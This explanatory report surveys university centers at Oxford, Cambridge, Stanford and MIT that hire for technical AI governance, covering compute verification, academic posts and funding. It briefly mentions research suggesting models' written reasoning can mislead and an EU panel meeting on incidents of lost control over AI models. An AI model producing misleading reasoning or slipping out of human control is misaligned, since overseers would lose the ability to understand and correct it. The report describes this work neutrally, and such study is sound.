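# University centers that hire researchers for technical AI governance

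## What is technical AI governance, and how do universities employ people to do it?

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tool-building that helps governments and other institutions govern artificial intelligence. A researcher in the field might test whether a new model gives useful help to someone building a weapon, design a device that records what the chips in a data center are doing, or work out whether a regulator could enforce a clause in a draft law. The work combines computer science and public policy. Several universities employ people to do it, chiefly Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and Harvard.

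*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. It also gives an overview of the field that later writers still use. The paper has 33 authors, led by one researcher at Stanford and one at Oxford, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in April 2025. Soder and Wei defined the field in almost the same words in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, their proposal for a 2026 workshop at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

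Reuel and colleagues describe three functions of technical AI governance. First, it can identify where someone needs to intervene. For instance, a public scorecard called the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows that AI developers report well on what their models can do and poorly on what effects the models have. Second, it can assess whether a proposed action would work. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, gives the example of watermarking, which hides a signal in AI output to mark it as machine-made. Policymakers promoted watermarking while its effectiveness was still uncertain. Third, it can build mechanisms a government can use to enforce a rule, reward people for following it or help them comply.

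Their taxonomy then sorts the field's open problems in two ways. One is by target, meaning the thing that someone wants to govern: data, compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), models and algorithms, or deployment. The other is by capacity, meaning what the governing body has to be able to do. There are six capacities:

- assessment, which covers measuring what a system can do and what harm it might cause;
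- access, which lets outsiders examine systems and data that a company holds;
- verification, or checking that a claim about a system is true;
- security, which protects systems and hardware against theft and tampering;
- operationalization, the work of turning a policy goal into a concrete technical requirement;
- ecosystem monitoring, which follows how AI as a whole is changing.

Technical AI governance includes model security, such as stopping thieves from copying a trained model, and compute verification, such as finding out what a data center has been computing. The data center problem requires many kinds of knowledge.

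### Checking a limit on training runs

Suppose several states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations until outside testers have approved the plan. An inspector visits a data center with 10,000 AI chips, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second. The owner declares a single 90-day training run, which had no approval. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Chips in a real training run fall well short of full speed because they wait for data and for one another. The run would have stayed within the limit at 30% of full speed (2.3 × 10^25 operations) but exceeded it at 50% (3.9 × 10^25). To tell whether the owner broke the rule, the inspector needs an estimate of that percentage, which only someone who knows how companies train large models can make.

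*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that estimate among the open research problems. In one of the paper's schemes, inspectors use power meters and other sensors to estimate the site's total computing, and re-run parts of the declared work on separate, physically secure machines to see whether the results match. The team needs machine-learning researchers who can recognize code and data that a cheating owner has designed to pass the partial re-run. It also needs hardware engineers to build the sensors and tamper-proof server cases, and security specialists who will assume from the start that the owner, or even the chip's supplier, is trying to deceive them. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could eventually trust such methods, but expect cheats to be able to get round them until the research advances substantially. Whistleblower programs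 and staff interviews are closer to ready because they need no new technology, but people who speak up need protection from their own state.

The inspector also has to find data centers that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of the inspector's job to fail as the limit falls. Analysts with satellite images can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The data center in the example is right at that threshold. If the limit were ten times lower, a data center a tenth the size could violate it. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, has located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A negotiator who doesn't know any of this may choose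 a limit that inspectors can't enforce.

Engineers also need to understand treaties. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that people often confuse when they compare AI to nuclear technology. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check inside a country that it is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms-control verification takes place between states under a protocol they have negotiated, and can be very intrusive or rely entirely on remote sensors. An engineer designing a monitoring device for a data center needs to know which kind of verification it is for, because that determines who installs it, who reads it and what it may reveal. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

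Commercial secrecy is one such obstacle. Belfield (2025) recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies keep their trade secrets in the buildings that an inspector would enter. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, which is reasonable for an engineering paper, but someone else has to address those problems. Policy writers have the opposite gap, in engineering. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), many treaty proposals depend on tools such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and none of these tools yet meets the standard that governance would require.

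A team can divide these subjects among its members, and most teams do. But someone has to notice that a gap of 20 percentage points in an engineer's estimate makes a treaty limit unenforceable, and then explain this to a diplomat. Bucknall says more generally that policymakers set the goals, technical experts determine what is feasible, and each group has to keep informing the other. Hybrid researchers can handle this exchange because they can do both technical AI work and policy, legal or social-science work. How many of them the field needs, as opposed to good specialists who talk to one another, is an open question.

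### The ladder of posts

Researchers in technical AI governance hold the same kinds of post as other academics, under rules that universities wrote for older subjects. The American entries in the table below follow the written rules of MIT (*5.3 Academic Research Staff Appointments* and *3.1 Search, Appointment, and Promotion Process for Faculty*) and Harvard (*Chapter 13G.1* of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and *A2. Voting Senior Faculty Appointments* of the Graduate School of Design). The entries for research assistants and senior research fellows describe common practice, which varies more from place to place.

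| Post | Who decides the hire | How long it lasts | Can it become permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | The department that will award the degree | Three to four years in the UK, usually five or more in the US | No |
| Research assistant | The academic or center with the money | Often one or two years | Rarely |
| Postdoc | At MIT, the department head or center director approves | At MIT, a year at a time, normally four years at most | No |
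| Senior research fellow (mainly a UK title) | A panel from the center or department | Usually as long as the funding | Sometimes, though the salary may still depend on grants |
| Research scientist | Usually a professor or center with funding; for MIT's senior rank, school and university committees must also agree | Five years, renewable, at Harvard; no end date for MIT's senior rank | In name at MIT, while the money lasts |
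| Tenure-track professor | The department proposes; the school and university review | Up to eight years at MIT before the tenure decision | Yes, through tenure |
| Professor of practice | The school or department | Up to five years at Harvard's design school, renewable | Not there; the post carries no tenure |

In this young field, a researcher's standing does not closely follow academic rank. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which runs Oxford's technical program, lists Ben Bucknall and Mauricio Baker as doctoral affiliates. Bucknall co-led the paper that defines the field, and Baker is first author on the verification study described above.

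A researcher's rank affects both their job security and whether they can be a principal investigator, the academic who holds a grant and is responsible for the people it employs. MIT postdocs cannot be principal investigators. Harvard research scientists need explicit permission from a dean, even though their post ordinarily requires a doctorate and five more years of research. A researcher in either position with an idea for a new monitoring tool must usually find a professor willing to hold the grant.

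Rules on outside work also matter, because people in this field hope to advise governments. MIT allows its senior research scientists to spend up to 20% of their time on outside professional activities and normally allows postdocs none. A postdoc can still brief officials if that is part of the funded project, but normally can't work as a consultant for a regulator.

MIT's senior research scientists come closest to a permanent career without a professorship. They must show research competence equal to that of a tenured professor, and their appointments have no end date, with a review at least every five years. MIT caps their number at 10% of its tenured faculty and generally expects them to raise the money for their own salaries. If the post ends, MIT must give them a year's notice. A postdoc gets three months' notice of non-renewal, or six after three years' service. MIT can also end a postdoc's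 appointment early, with the same notice, if the funding shrinks. Harvard's research scientists hold posts that depend on "funding and space" and belong to a professional track that does not lead to a faculty appointment.

Tenure is a permanent academic appointment that a university can end only for serious cause or in exceptional situations such as a financial emergency. In the United States, an assistant professor works toward tenure on a fixed timetable, usually about six years, and must leave if denied it. Michigan State University's *tenure clock timeline* places the decision in the sixth year and gives unsuccessful candidates a seventh to find another job. *Chapter 3* of Worcester Polytechnic Institute's faculty handbook also schedules the review for the sixth year. MIT allows more time, and a faculty appointment there ends after eight years without tenure, barring extensions, according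 to the MIT School of Science's *Information on the School of Science's standards and processes for faculty promotions*. Reviewers focus largely on publications, and Soder and Wei note that technical AI governance still lacks a regular publication venue of its own.

### Centers, departments and soft money

A university department covers a discipline, such as computer science or law. It teaches, awards degrees and usually controls the permanent posts. A center focuses on a subject, such as AI governance, and can bring together people from different departments. It usually relies on outside funding and cannot grant tenure by itself.

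Centers have far more freedom in hiring research staff than in admitting doctoral students or promoting professors. At Oxford, an applicant who wants a doctoral studentship in technical AI governance by the direct route proposes a project to a department, even though the center is much of the reason for coming. At MIT, recommendations to reappoint or promote a professor must start in a department. But a center's director can approve a postdoc, and an MIT center can even be the home of a senior research scientist when no department fits, if its steering committee and the university's reviewers agree. A center can therefore often hire a researcher whose work spans fields and whom no single department would have looked for, but it needs a department's consent to make that person a professor.

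Funding divides the posts in much the same way. Soft money is salary funding that comes from time-limited grants or gifts and ends with them. A permanent line is a salary that the university has committed to pay from its continuing budget, using income such as tuition fees and endowment. A job title reveals little about how a post is funded. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Policies and Guidelines on Appointment of Research Professors* allows either a department or a research center to propose a research professor, but the length of the appointment depends on the available funding, and the contract runs for a year at a time. An MIT senior research scientist has a contract with no end date but may still have to find next year's salary. "Permanent" can therefore describe the contract, the money or both, so a candidate comparing two offers has to ask about each.

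In the United Kingdom, the Education Reform Act 1988 ended American-style tenure for new academic appointments. Lecturers and associate professors who pass a probationary period, commonly three to five years, instead receive an open-ended contract. Probation is generally easier to pass than an American tenure review, but it leads to weaker protection, since a university can make someone redundant if it closes their post.

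In Britain, under regulations that took effect in 2002, an employee who has worked for four years on successive fixed-term contracts normally becomes permanent, unless the employer can justify another fixed term. The United States has no equivalent national rule for universities. In practice, the British protection is weaker for anyone whose salary comes from a grant, because the university may issue an open-ended contract and then begin redundancy proceedings when the grant runs out. A grant-funded senior research fellow at a British center is therefore in roughly the same position as MIT's senior research scientist.

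## Which centers at Oxford and Cambridge hire, and for what work?

Oxford has a program named for technical AI governance and recruits doctoral students and postdocs for it. Cambridge has two older centers that study the risks and social effects of AI, and a single team does most of their technical governance work.

### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was founded in 2023. Its two directors are Robert Trager, a social scientist who studies international relations and the regulation of frontier AI, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. The Initiative has strands on frontier AI governance, international governance, China, technical governance and hardware governance. Its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) also describes work on companies' risk management, AI in the financial system, and how to build institutions that can govern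 AI.

The Initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that supports research on large practical problems rather than on one discipline. The School launched its program on the risks of AI alongside two others, on reaching net-zero emissions and on finding metals for the energy transition. It can't award doctorates, but it can host both Osborne and Trager, though a politics department would have struggled to judge Osborne's work and an engineering department would have struggled with Trager's.

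That is probably the main reason the Initiative runs its technical program jointly with the Department of Engineering Science, which can. The department also has equipment that a policy institute would not normally own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG?* says its doctoral students can use clusters of AI chips, computing facilities with power monitoring, and robotics laboratories. Students can use the power monitoring to test on real machines whether power meters would help an inspector check a data center. Each student also gets a budget for compute.

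Fazl Barez leads the technical program day to day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists Barez as a senior researcher and principal investigator, so at least one person in the program can hold a grant without being a professor. Barez also taught the Initiative's first course, on AI safety and alignment, in the engineering department.

The postdocs who arrived in autumn 2025 had no obvious background in governance. Rivka Mitchell wrote an Oxford mathematics thesis on random graphs, which are networks whose links form by chance. Isaac Friend's thesis, in computer science, was about working out cause and effect in quantum networks. The Initiative evidently thought that strong mathematicians could learn the policy side after they arrived. In early 2026, however, it was looking for a postdoc in AI and risk to lead research on the effects of advanced AI and work with policymakers and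 international organizations, according to TSG Lab's *Vacancies*, a list kept by an Oxford research group. In April 2026 it also invited applications to a program that teaches social scientists about AI. The Initiative seems to recruit both technical and policy researchers and train them in the other field, which makes sense if few people already know both.

Many people on the Initiative's staff list are affiliates with jobs elsewhere, so the list can make it seem to employ more people than it does. Of the affiliates who joined in 2025, Patricia Paskov worked on AI evaluations at RAND, an American policy research organization, and Tim Rudner was an assistant professor of statistics in Toronto. Others came from a consultancy, a standards group and a career in banking. Affiliates bring expertise and contacts without drawing a salary from the Initiative. They are also a good sign of its influence.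 The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) lists affiliates in senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI safety institute among the Initiative's achievements.

### Oxford's doctoral studentships

Most of the places in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's technical program are for doctoral (DPhil) students. Seven students started in autumn 2025, when the Initiative announced two new postdocs. The Initiative's *Studentship Structure* sets out two ways to get a studentship.

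Applicants on the direct route propose a research project to either the Department of Computer Science or the Department of Engineering Science, and coursework is optional. Applicants on the other route join a doctoral training center, Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), through one of the same departments. They spend a year on advanced technical courses before the Initiative matches them to a governance project. The direct route suits someone who already knows what they want to study, while AIMS gives a good engineer a year before they have to choose a question.

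On both routes, the department must accept the applicant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *How to Apply?* tells candidates to apply directly to the department and then email the program manager, so that the program's panel can also review their applications. For entry in 2026, direct applicants had to complete their applications by December 2, 2025, to compete for the department's funding, but the Initiative was willing to consider applications until March 2026 if it still had studentships. The department assesses the applicant's ability to do a doctorate in engineering or computer science, while the panel considers whether the project would help anyone govern AI.

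Both routes have technical entry requirements, and neither goes through politics, law or public policy. For the AIMS CDT's joint studentship with the Initiative, *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* required a first-class or strong upper-second-class degree in computer science, engineering, physics, mathematics, statistics or a related subject, but not a master's degree. Applicants also had to show an interest in at least some of the center's four themes: machine learning, robotics and vision, networks of sensors and other physical systems, and control and verification. A lawyer who had taught herself to program would find it hard to get one of these studentships, but she could still take a doctorate elsewhere in Oxford and become an affiliate, as Luise Eder did from the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies.

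Students get their policy training through supervision, with one supervisor from engineering or computer science and another from governance, policy or law. The supervisors for the 2026 AIMS studentship were Osborne and Trager. The other technical faculty in the program include Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control; Philip Torr, who holds a chair in computer vision and machine learning; and Jakob Foerster, an associate professor. Abate's subject is unusually relevant to regulators, since verification here means proving mathematically that a system will behave as its specification requires.

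The project AIMS advertised followed the three functions of technical AI governance that Reuel and colleagues set out. The student might develop ways to detect bias in data, to verify the computations in a training run, or to let outside auditors examine an AI system without exposing private information. The Initiative's own priorities are similar and cover the governance of computing infrastructure, auditing that protects privacy, model evaluations, technical standards, information security, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

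Some students are already established in policy when they begin. Mauricio Baker had worked on verification before starting the doctorate in 2025, and spoke about its technical side as a RAND researcher at a New York conference that summer. Ben Bucknall spent part of the degree as a visiting scholar at Stanford, studying how to check that a company that keeps its model private is serving the model it says it is serving. Bucknall was then due to return and teach a course on AI governance to the AIMS students. These outside ties help Oxford because the students bring in knowledge of what governments want. The ties also give students other places to work when they finish.

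### What the Oxford team produces

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez and others, is one of the Initiative's best-known technical papers of 2025. It argues that the reasoning steps many AI models write out before they answer can mislead, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. A model may write a tidy argument that had little to do with its answer, and an official might take that argument as a record of how the model reached its decision. If the paper is right, a law that required companies to keep readable reasoning logs would not by itself let an investigator find out why a system did something harmful. The argument depends mainly on machine-learning expertise, but policy knowledge helps in seeing why it matters, because the accuracy of the steps becomes important when somebody proposes to rely on them.

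The report *Verification for International AI Governance*, led by doctoral affiliate Ben Harack, needed a more even mix of political and technical work. It examines several agreements that states might make about AI and how each side could find out whether the others were complying. The political problem is that governments may refuse to sign an agreement they can't check. The answers are partly technical, because what a state can check depends on its instruments. Harack gave the keynote and Baker gave the technical talk at the 2025 New York conference, which brought together more than 55 experts to discuss verification.

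A group led by Marta Ziosi does a third kind of work, on risk management. Ziosi helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. One of the group's memos compares AI companies' own safety frameworks with international risk management standards, and identifies where they agree and where one could strengthen the other. Doing this well requires knowing both what a standards body means by a risk threshold and whether a company's test could detect that a model had crossed it.

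*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the group's larger report, shows how the Initiative finds such people. Its 29 authors include Rudner, the statistician in Toronto; Paskov, the evaluations specialist from RAND; Eder, from socio-legal studies; a research analyst from the AI Standards Lab; and Trager. Several are affiliates whom Oxford employs part-time or not at all. The Initiative can therefore draw on a much wider range of skills than its own staff have, but it depends on other employers to give the affiliates time for the work.

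The Initiative has also run an expert survey and public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI, the sort of rule that caused trouble for the inspector with 10,000 chips. Participants broadly supported setting different thresholds for different purposes and combining technical measures with information about how people use a system. They disagreed about thresholds based on compute. This suggests that a limit defined by a single number of arithmetic operations would face opposition from some of the specialists who would have to apply it, though it doesn't establish which limit a government should choose.

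By late 2026 the team was concentrating more on measurement. In an article that year, Osborne and Barez argued that people cannot tell with existing instruments whether AI is slipping out of human control, and that better instruments are a realistic way to restrain both the technology and the companies that own it. The Initiative's recent publications include a research agenda for automated model audits and a system for generating test environments to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Future technical positions will probably emphasize measurement too.

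### Cambridge's two centers

The Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in November 2023, contains three centers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk works on dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the nature, ethics and effects of AI, with partners at Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The third center is for "human-inspired" AI.

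The Institute is part of Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, the university said at the launch. The School oversees both Cambridge centers and mostly deals with philosophers, historians and scholars of literature. Oxford's technical program partners with engineers and sends its doctoral applicants to departments of engineering and computer science. Being in the School does not prevent the Cambridge centers from hiring computer scientists, but it may affect which colleagues sit on a hiring panel and what they recognize as good work.

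In 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed 53 staff across the three centers and the central office, and its *Academic staff* page listed 27 of them as academic. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, is academic director of the Future of Intelligence center and co-directs the Institute. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist, directs the existential-risk center and works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to manage catastrophic risks. Amadae came from Helsinki in March 2025, after Matthew Connelly left to lead AI initiatives at Columbia University.

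The main exception to this emphasis on the humanities and social sciences is the Kinds of Intelligence team at the Future of Intelligence center, which measures what AI systems can do. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-leads its evaluation laboratory, trained in computer science and in logic and the philosophy of science. The University of Cambridge's page *Professor José Hernández-Orallo* lists a 2026 paper in *Nature* on general scales for evaluating AI and another in *Science* on how much testing a given risk warrants. The scales rate each task by how much of each ability it demands, so a model's results on one set of tasks can help predict how it will do on others. That would help regulators, who usually have to decide about uses that nobody has tested.

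Lorenzo Pacchiardi, a colleague on the team, is a clear example of a hybrid researcher. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Lorenzo Pacchiardi*, before Cambridge Pacchiardi earned a doctorate in statistics and machine learning at Oxford, evaluated large language models, and worked on technical standards for the EU's AI Act at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Pacchiardi now leads a project to build a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) that measures how well AI agents handle real data-science work.

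In October 2025 the center advertised for a research assistant to help with the project. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Fixed Term)* (2025) describes a job that involves coordinating with the companies, nonprofits and academics who supply the tasks, running AI agents on those tasks, and helping to build the language models that grade the results. Applicants needed strong programming skills and experience in evaluating language models, as well as professional experience in data science. They did not need any knowledge of policy. The post was technical, and the people running the project connected the work to governance.

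The existential-risk center came closer to seeking someone with both technical and policy skills. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025) advertised a one-year post, funded by a donation, to study how AI might increase the risk of an accidental or deliberate biological catastrophe. It called for a doctorate in a technical subject such as biology, computer science or engineering, an interest in policy, and the ability to engage critically with technical policy documents. The researcher would work through research questions drawn up with senior colleagues. Testing whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen is a central problem in technical AI governance, but this post called for analysis and commentary more than for building such tests.

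The university's other advertisements for the two centers in 2026 were for different work:

- an *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, to teach on a new master's degree and do research on anything from future technologies to disaster management;
- a *Teaching Associate* for the same degree, which draws on geography, international relations and philosophy among other subjects;
- a *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds*, to study how people make moral judgments about AI systems that seem to have minds;
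- a *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx*, for a project that helps civil servants to find and use research;
- a *Research Associate* on environmental problems that could contribute to a global catastrophe.

None of the five posts is in technical AI governance, though a computer scientist could apply for the assistant professorship, and modeling skills would help. On this evidence, the Cambridge centers hire mainly for the social sciences, the humanities and general global risk research, with occasional technical jobs tied to particular projects. Lawyers are less prominent in the advertisements than one might expect for centers that study regulation.

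Cambridge has more influence on the people who enforce the rules than you would guess from job advertisements. The EU has appointed 60 independent experts to advise on how to apply the AI Act to general-purpose models, including how to evaluate them and measure the compute behind them. Three of the experts, Hernández-Orallo, Pacchiardi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are from the Future of Intelligence center, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *CFI members at EU scientific panel*. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* reports that the members chose Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Oxford's Abate is also a member. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models and whether it will remain possible to monitor what models are doing.

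Students do some of this work in Cambridge as well. The AI Agent Index, a good example of ecosystem monitoring, uses public information and correspondence with developers to examine what companies disclose about 30 advanced AI agents. The team found that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about safety. Leon Staufer led the latest update while studying for a master's degree at the Future of Intelligence center, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The center produced the index without creating a research post for Staufer.

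### Who holds the permanent posts?

Neither university says on its staff lists which contracts are permanent, so readers can only infer this from job titles and usual practice at British universities. At Oxford, the professors in engineering and computer science almost certainly have the safest posts. Torr's chair is in computer vision and machine learning, and Foerster and Abate also hold ordinary academic titles, which normally come with open-ended contracts. If the Initiative closed, all three could continue their other research. The postdocs who work only on AI governance would need new jobs, and so perhaps would senior researchers such as Barez, depending on how Oxford funds them.

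The Cambridge centers have academic posts of their own because they teach. Claire Benn, who directs a master's program at the Future of Intelligence center, is an associate professor there, and Lucius Caviola is an assistant professor in social science. Pacchiardi and Shahar Avin, who works at the existential-risk center, are assistant *research* professors, a title that at Cambridge usually means the job depends on research funding. Most of the people there who do technical work on governance therefore seem to have less job security than the colleagues who teach. Umang Bhatt, an assistant professor in trustworthy AI at the Institute's third center, may be an exception.

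Even posts with teaching titles may not be permanent. Cambridge had funding for the assistant professorship in global risk for three years "in the first instance." In late 2024, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk advertised for a new director. The listing, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered one year, during which the center would make the case for a permanent post. That case depended on the success of the new master's degree. The director's duties included raising funds and securing the center's long-term place in the university.

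The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes the new director as a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki. Hernández-Orallo is on partial leave from a professorship in Valencia. Tenure abroad makes it much easier to accept an uncertain job in Cambridge, but younger researchers rarely have a permanent post to fall back on.

Oxford and Cambridge offer different routes to a permanent job, and neither appears to have created a permanent post specifically for technical AI governance. A researcher who wants to stay at Oxford would probably have to persuade an engineering or computer science department to hire them for their technical work. At Cambridge, the better chance is to teach on a master's degree that attracts enough students to pay for the post.

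## Which centers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and other American universities hire?

Stanford, MIT and Harvard all employ people who do technical AI governance, but none appears to have a program of that name, though Oxford does. Job titles are therefore a poor guide, and applicants have to look at what a group produces. American centers often mix technical governance with general AI research and AI policy work, sometimes within a single research group. General AI research can make models safer or more capable without being much use to a regulator, and much AI policy work relies on other people's technical findings.

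### Stanford

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) draws faculty from across the university. James Landay, a computer scientist, directs it, and its associate directors include the political theorist Rob Reich and the law professors Daniel Ho and Julian Nyarko. HAI's policy staff explain research to officials and write their own policy papers. Every August, HAI runs a three-day boot camp for senior congressional staff.

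It also advises governments on request. Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* lists an October 2026 response to the Food and Drug Administration, with recommendations from 16 authors on medical devices that use generative AI. In September, Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information, advised California on carrying out its frontier AI transparency law. These are policy documents, but they depend on technical knowledge. HAI's policy research grants are open to technical and social-science proposals, so it also funds some of the underlying research.

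Stanford's best-known technical governance work comes from the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grew out of HAI in 2021. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. CRFM's director, Percy Liang, is an associate professor of computer science who works on open-source models and rigorous benchmarking, according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang*. He first planned to build a copy of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but soon expanded the plan to include testing and documenting such models in public. In Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), he says that buyers of AI services need something like a nutrition label.

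The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the scorecard that Reuel and colleagues use as an example, is the CRFM project closest to technical AI governance. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) treats as a loss of earlier progress. Some of the fall may come from changes in the index, because CRFM made several indicators harder to meet and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. A regulator would find it more useful to know that companies were most secretive about their training data and training compute. An inspector checking a limit on training runs would therefore get little help from what they publish.

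Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the index, is now a senior research scholar at HAI. In Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), he describes moving from building and evaluating AI to governing it after starting a doctorate in 2020. Universities could no longer easily afford to build the most advanced models, but governments still needed independent experts. One result was a paper by 26 authors from 17 organizations on "marginal risk," the extra danger that an openly available model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Evaluators can measure this. If a model helps an attacker no more than a search engine does, banning its release would prevent little harm. Bommasani says the work informed a federal report on open models.

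Ho directs the third Stanford unit, the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), at the law school. He is a professor of law and political science and, by courtesy, of computer science, according to Stanford HAI's *Daniel E. Ho*. A courtesy appointment usually recognizes a connection to a department outside the person's main one. The lab's staff include engineers, data scientists and legal experts, according to Stanford University's *Executive Director, Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), Stanford Law School* (2025).

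Much of RegLab's work uses AI to help government. San Francisco's city attorney has used one of its tools to search the city's laws for outdated requirements that officials could repeal, and another tool helped Santa Clara County find racist restrictions in old property deeds. The lab also studies how to regulate AI itself. In June 2025, Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Ho recommended a system for reporting failures and harms that AI causes after its release. Drug regulators already collect such reports about medicines. A reporting system for AI would be a clear case of technical governance, because someone has to decide which details of a failure investigators will need.

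RegLab looks for quantitative skills first. Its full-time research fellows, who have not yet started a doctorate, need a bachelor's degree in a subject such as computer science, statistics or economics, and policy is not among the subjects listed, according to Stanford University's *Research Fellow, Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), Stanford Law School*. Fellows work on projects with government agencies and have coauthored articles in law reviews and scientific journals. Some have gone on to doctorates in computer science or political science and others to law school, so the lab trains hybrid researchers as well as hiring them.

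Stanford RegLab's *Work With Us* also invites applications from data scientists, policy analysts and postdocs. The postdoc advertised in autumn 2026 covers AI in law, AI in the public sector, and AI policy and regulation. The successful applicant will look for agency problems that existing methods can't solve, then develop new methods and publish them. Applicants who want to work only on frontier models may want to ask how much of the job concerns AI policy and regulation.

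Researchers also work on technical governance in Stanford's ordinary computer science laboratories. Anka Reuel, who co-led the paper that defines the field, is a doctoral candidate in computer science and works in two of them. A Stanford syllabus for a course on AI governance lists her with Reich and the law professor Nate Persily. A postdoc could take a similar route through the Stanford AI Laboratory's fellowship, which is for general AI research. *SAIL Postdoctoral Fellows* mentions AI's effects on society as one of many possible subjects. Applicants must name at least two professors they want to work with, so a governance project would need a professor interested in it.

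### MIT

MIT FutureTech, one of the largest American groups in the area, studies progress in computing and its economic effects. It is part of both MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the business school's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Neil Thompson founded the group in 2019 and has since attracted more than $25 million in funding, according to the Initiative's *Neil Thompson*. He was an assistant professor at the business school and now leads FutureTech as a principal research scientist, which is not a professorial post.

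MIT FutureTech's *Team* page lists seven research scientists, five postdocs and eight doctoral students, along with research assistants and software developers. Most of the professors listed are affiliates. The group is unusually open to people who want a research career without a faculty post, though many of its staff study the economics of computing and do little work on governance.

FutureTech's main governance project is the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Its best-known product, the AI Risk Repository, is a database of more than 1,600 risks extracted from over 65 published frameworks and papers. The team sorts these risks into common categories. Before the repository existed, a government drawing up a list of AI risks had to reconcile documents that used different words for the same danger. The team has also built related tools to classify real incidents and compare ways of reducing risk, and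 it is working with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to map which laws and governance documents address which risks. Reuel and colleagues would call most of this work ecosystem monitoring.

Companies and officials use the database. Credo AI, which sells governance software, built a set of controls on it, and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments, cites the team's work. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* reports more than 370,000 website users, although visits are weak evidence that anyone made a better decision. The database is compiled from other people's documents, and a risk can appear in dozens of frameworks because it is fashionable, so the number of entries is no guide to how likely or serious it is. The Initiative tries to address this by asking experts to rank the most pressing risks.

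Few of the core team's eight members come from AI research. Alexander Saeri, the project director, has a doctorate in social psychology, and Peter Slattery, who leads the repository, has one in information systems. Kun Zhao is a behavioral scientist. Simon Mylius, who built the tracker that classifies AI incidents, led engineering teams for more than a decade and now applies engineering methods to technical governance. Robert Gambee is a software engineer with a background in AI research. This mixture suits the project because much of the work is reviewing literature and classifying what it contains, which social scientists learn to do systematically.

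MIT FutureTech has also advertised a more technical job, a postdoc in AI performance and safety. It asked for someone to run machine-learning experiments on questions such as whether a researcher can predict that a system will be safe before training it. This is general AI research, but a regulator would have an immediate use for the answer. For example, the imaginary treaty discussed earlier required outside testers to approve large training runs in advance, and that approval would mean very little if nobody could predict a model's dangers from its training plan.

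In the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT's CSAIL, computer scientists also work on policy questions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science, leads the group (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell*). The group studies how to look inside AI models, how to learn from human feedback, and what social institutions need to oversee AI. As at Oxford, prospective doctoral students apply to a department, in this case Hadfield-Menell's.

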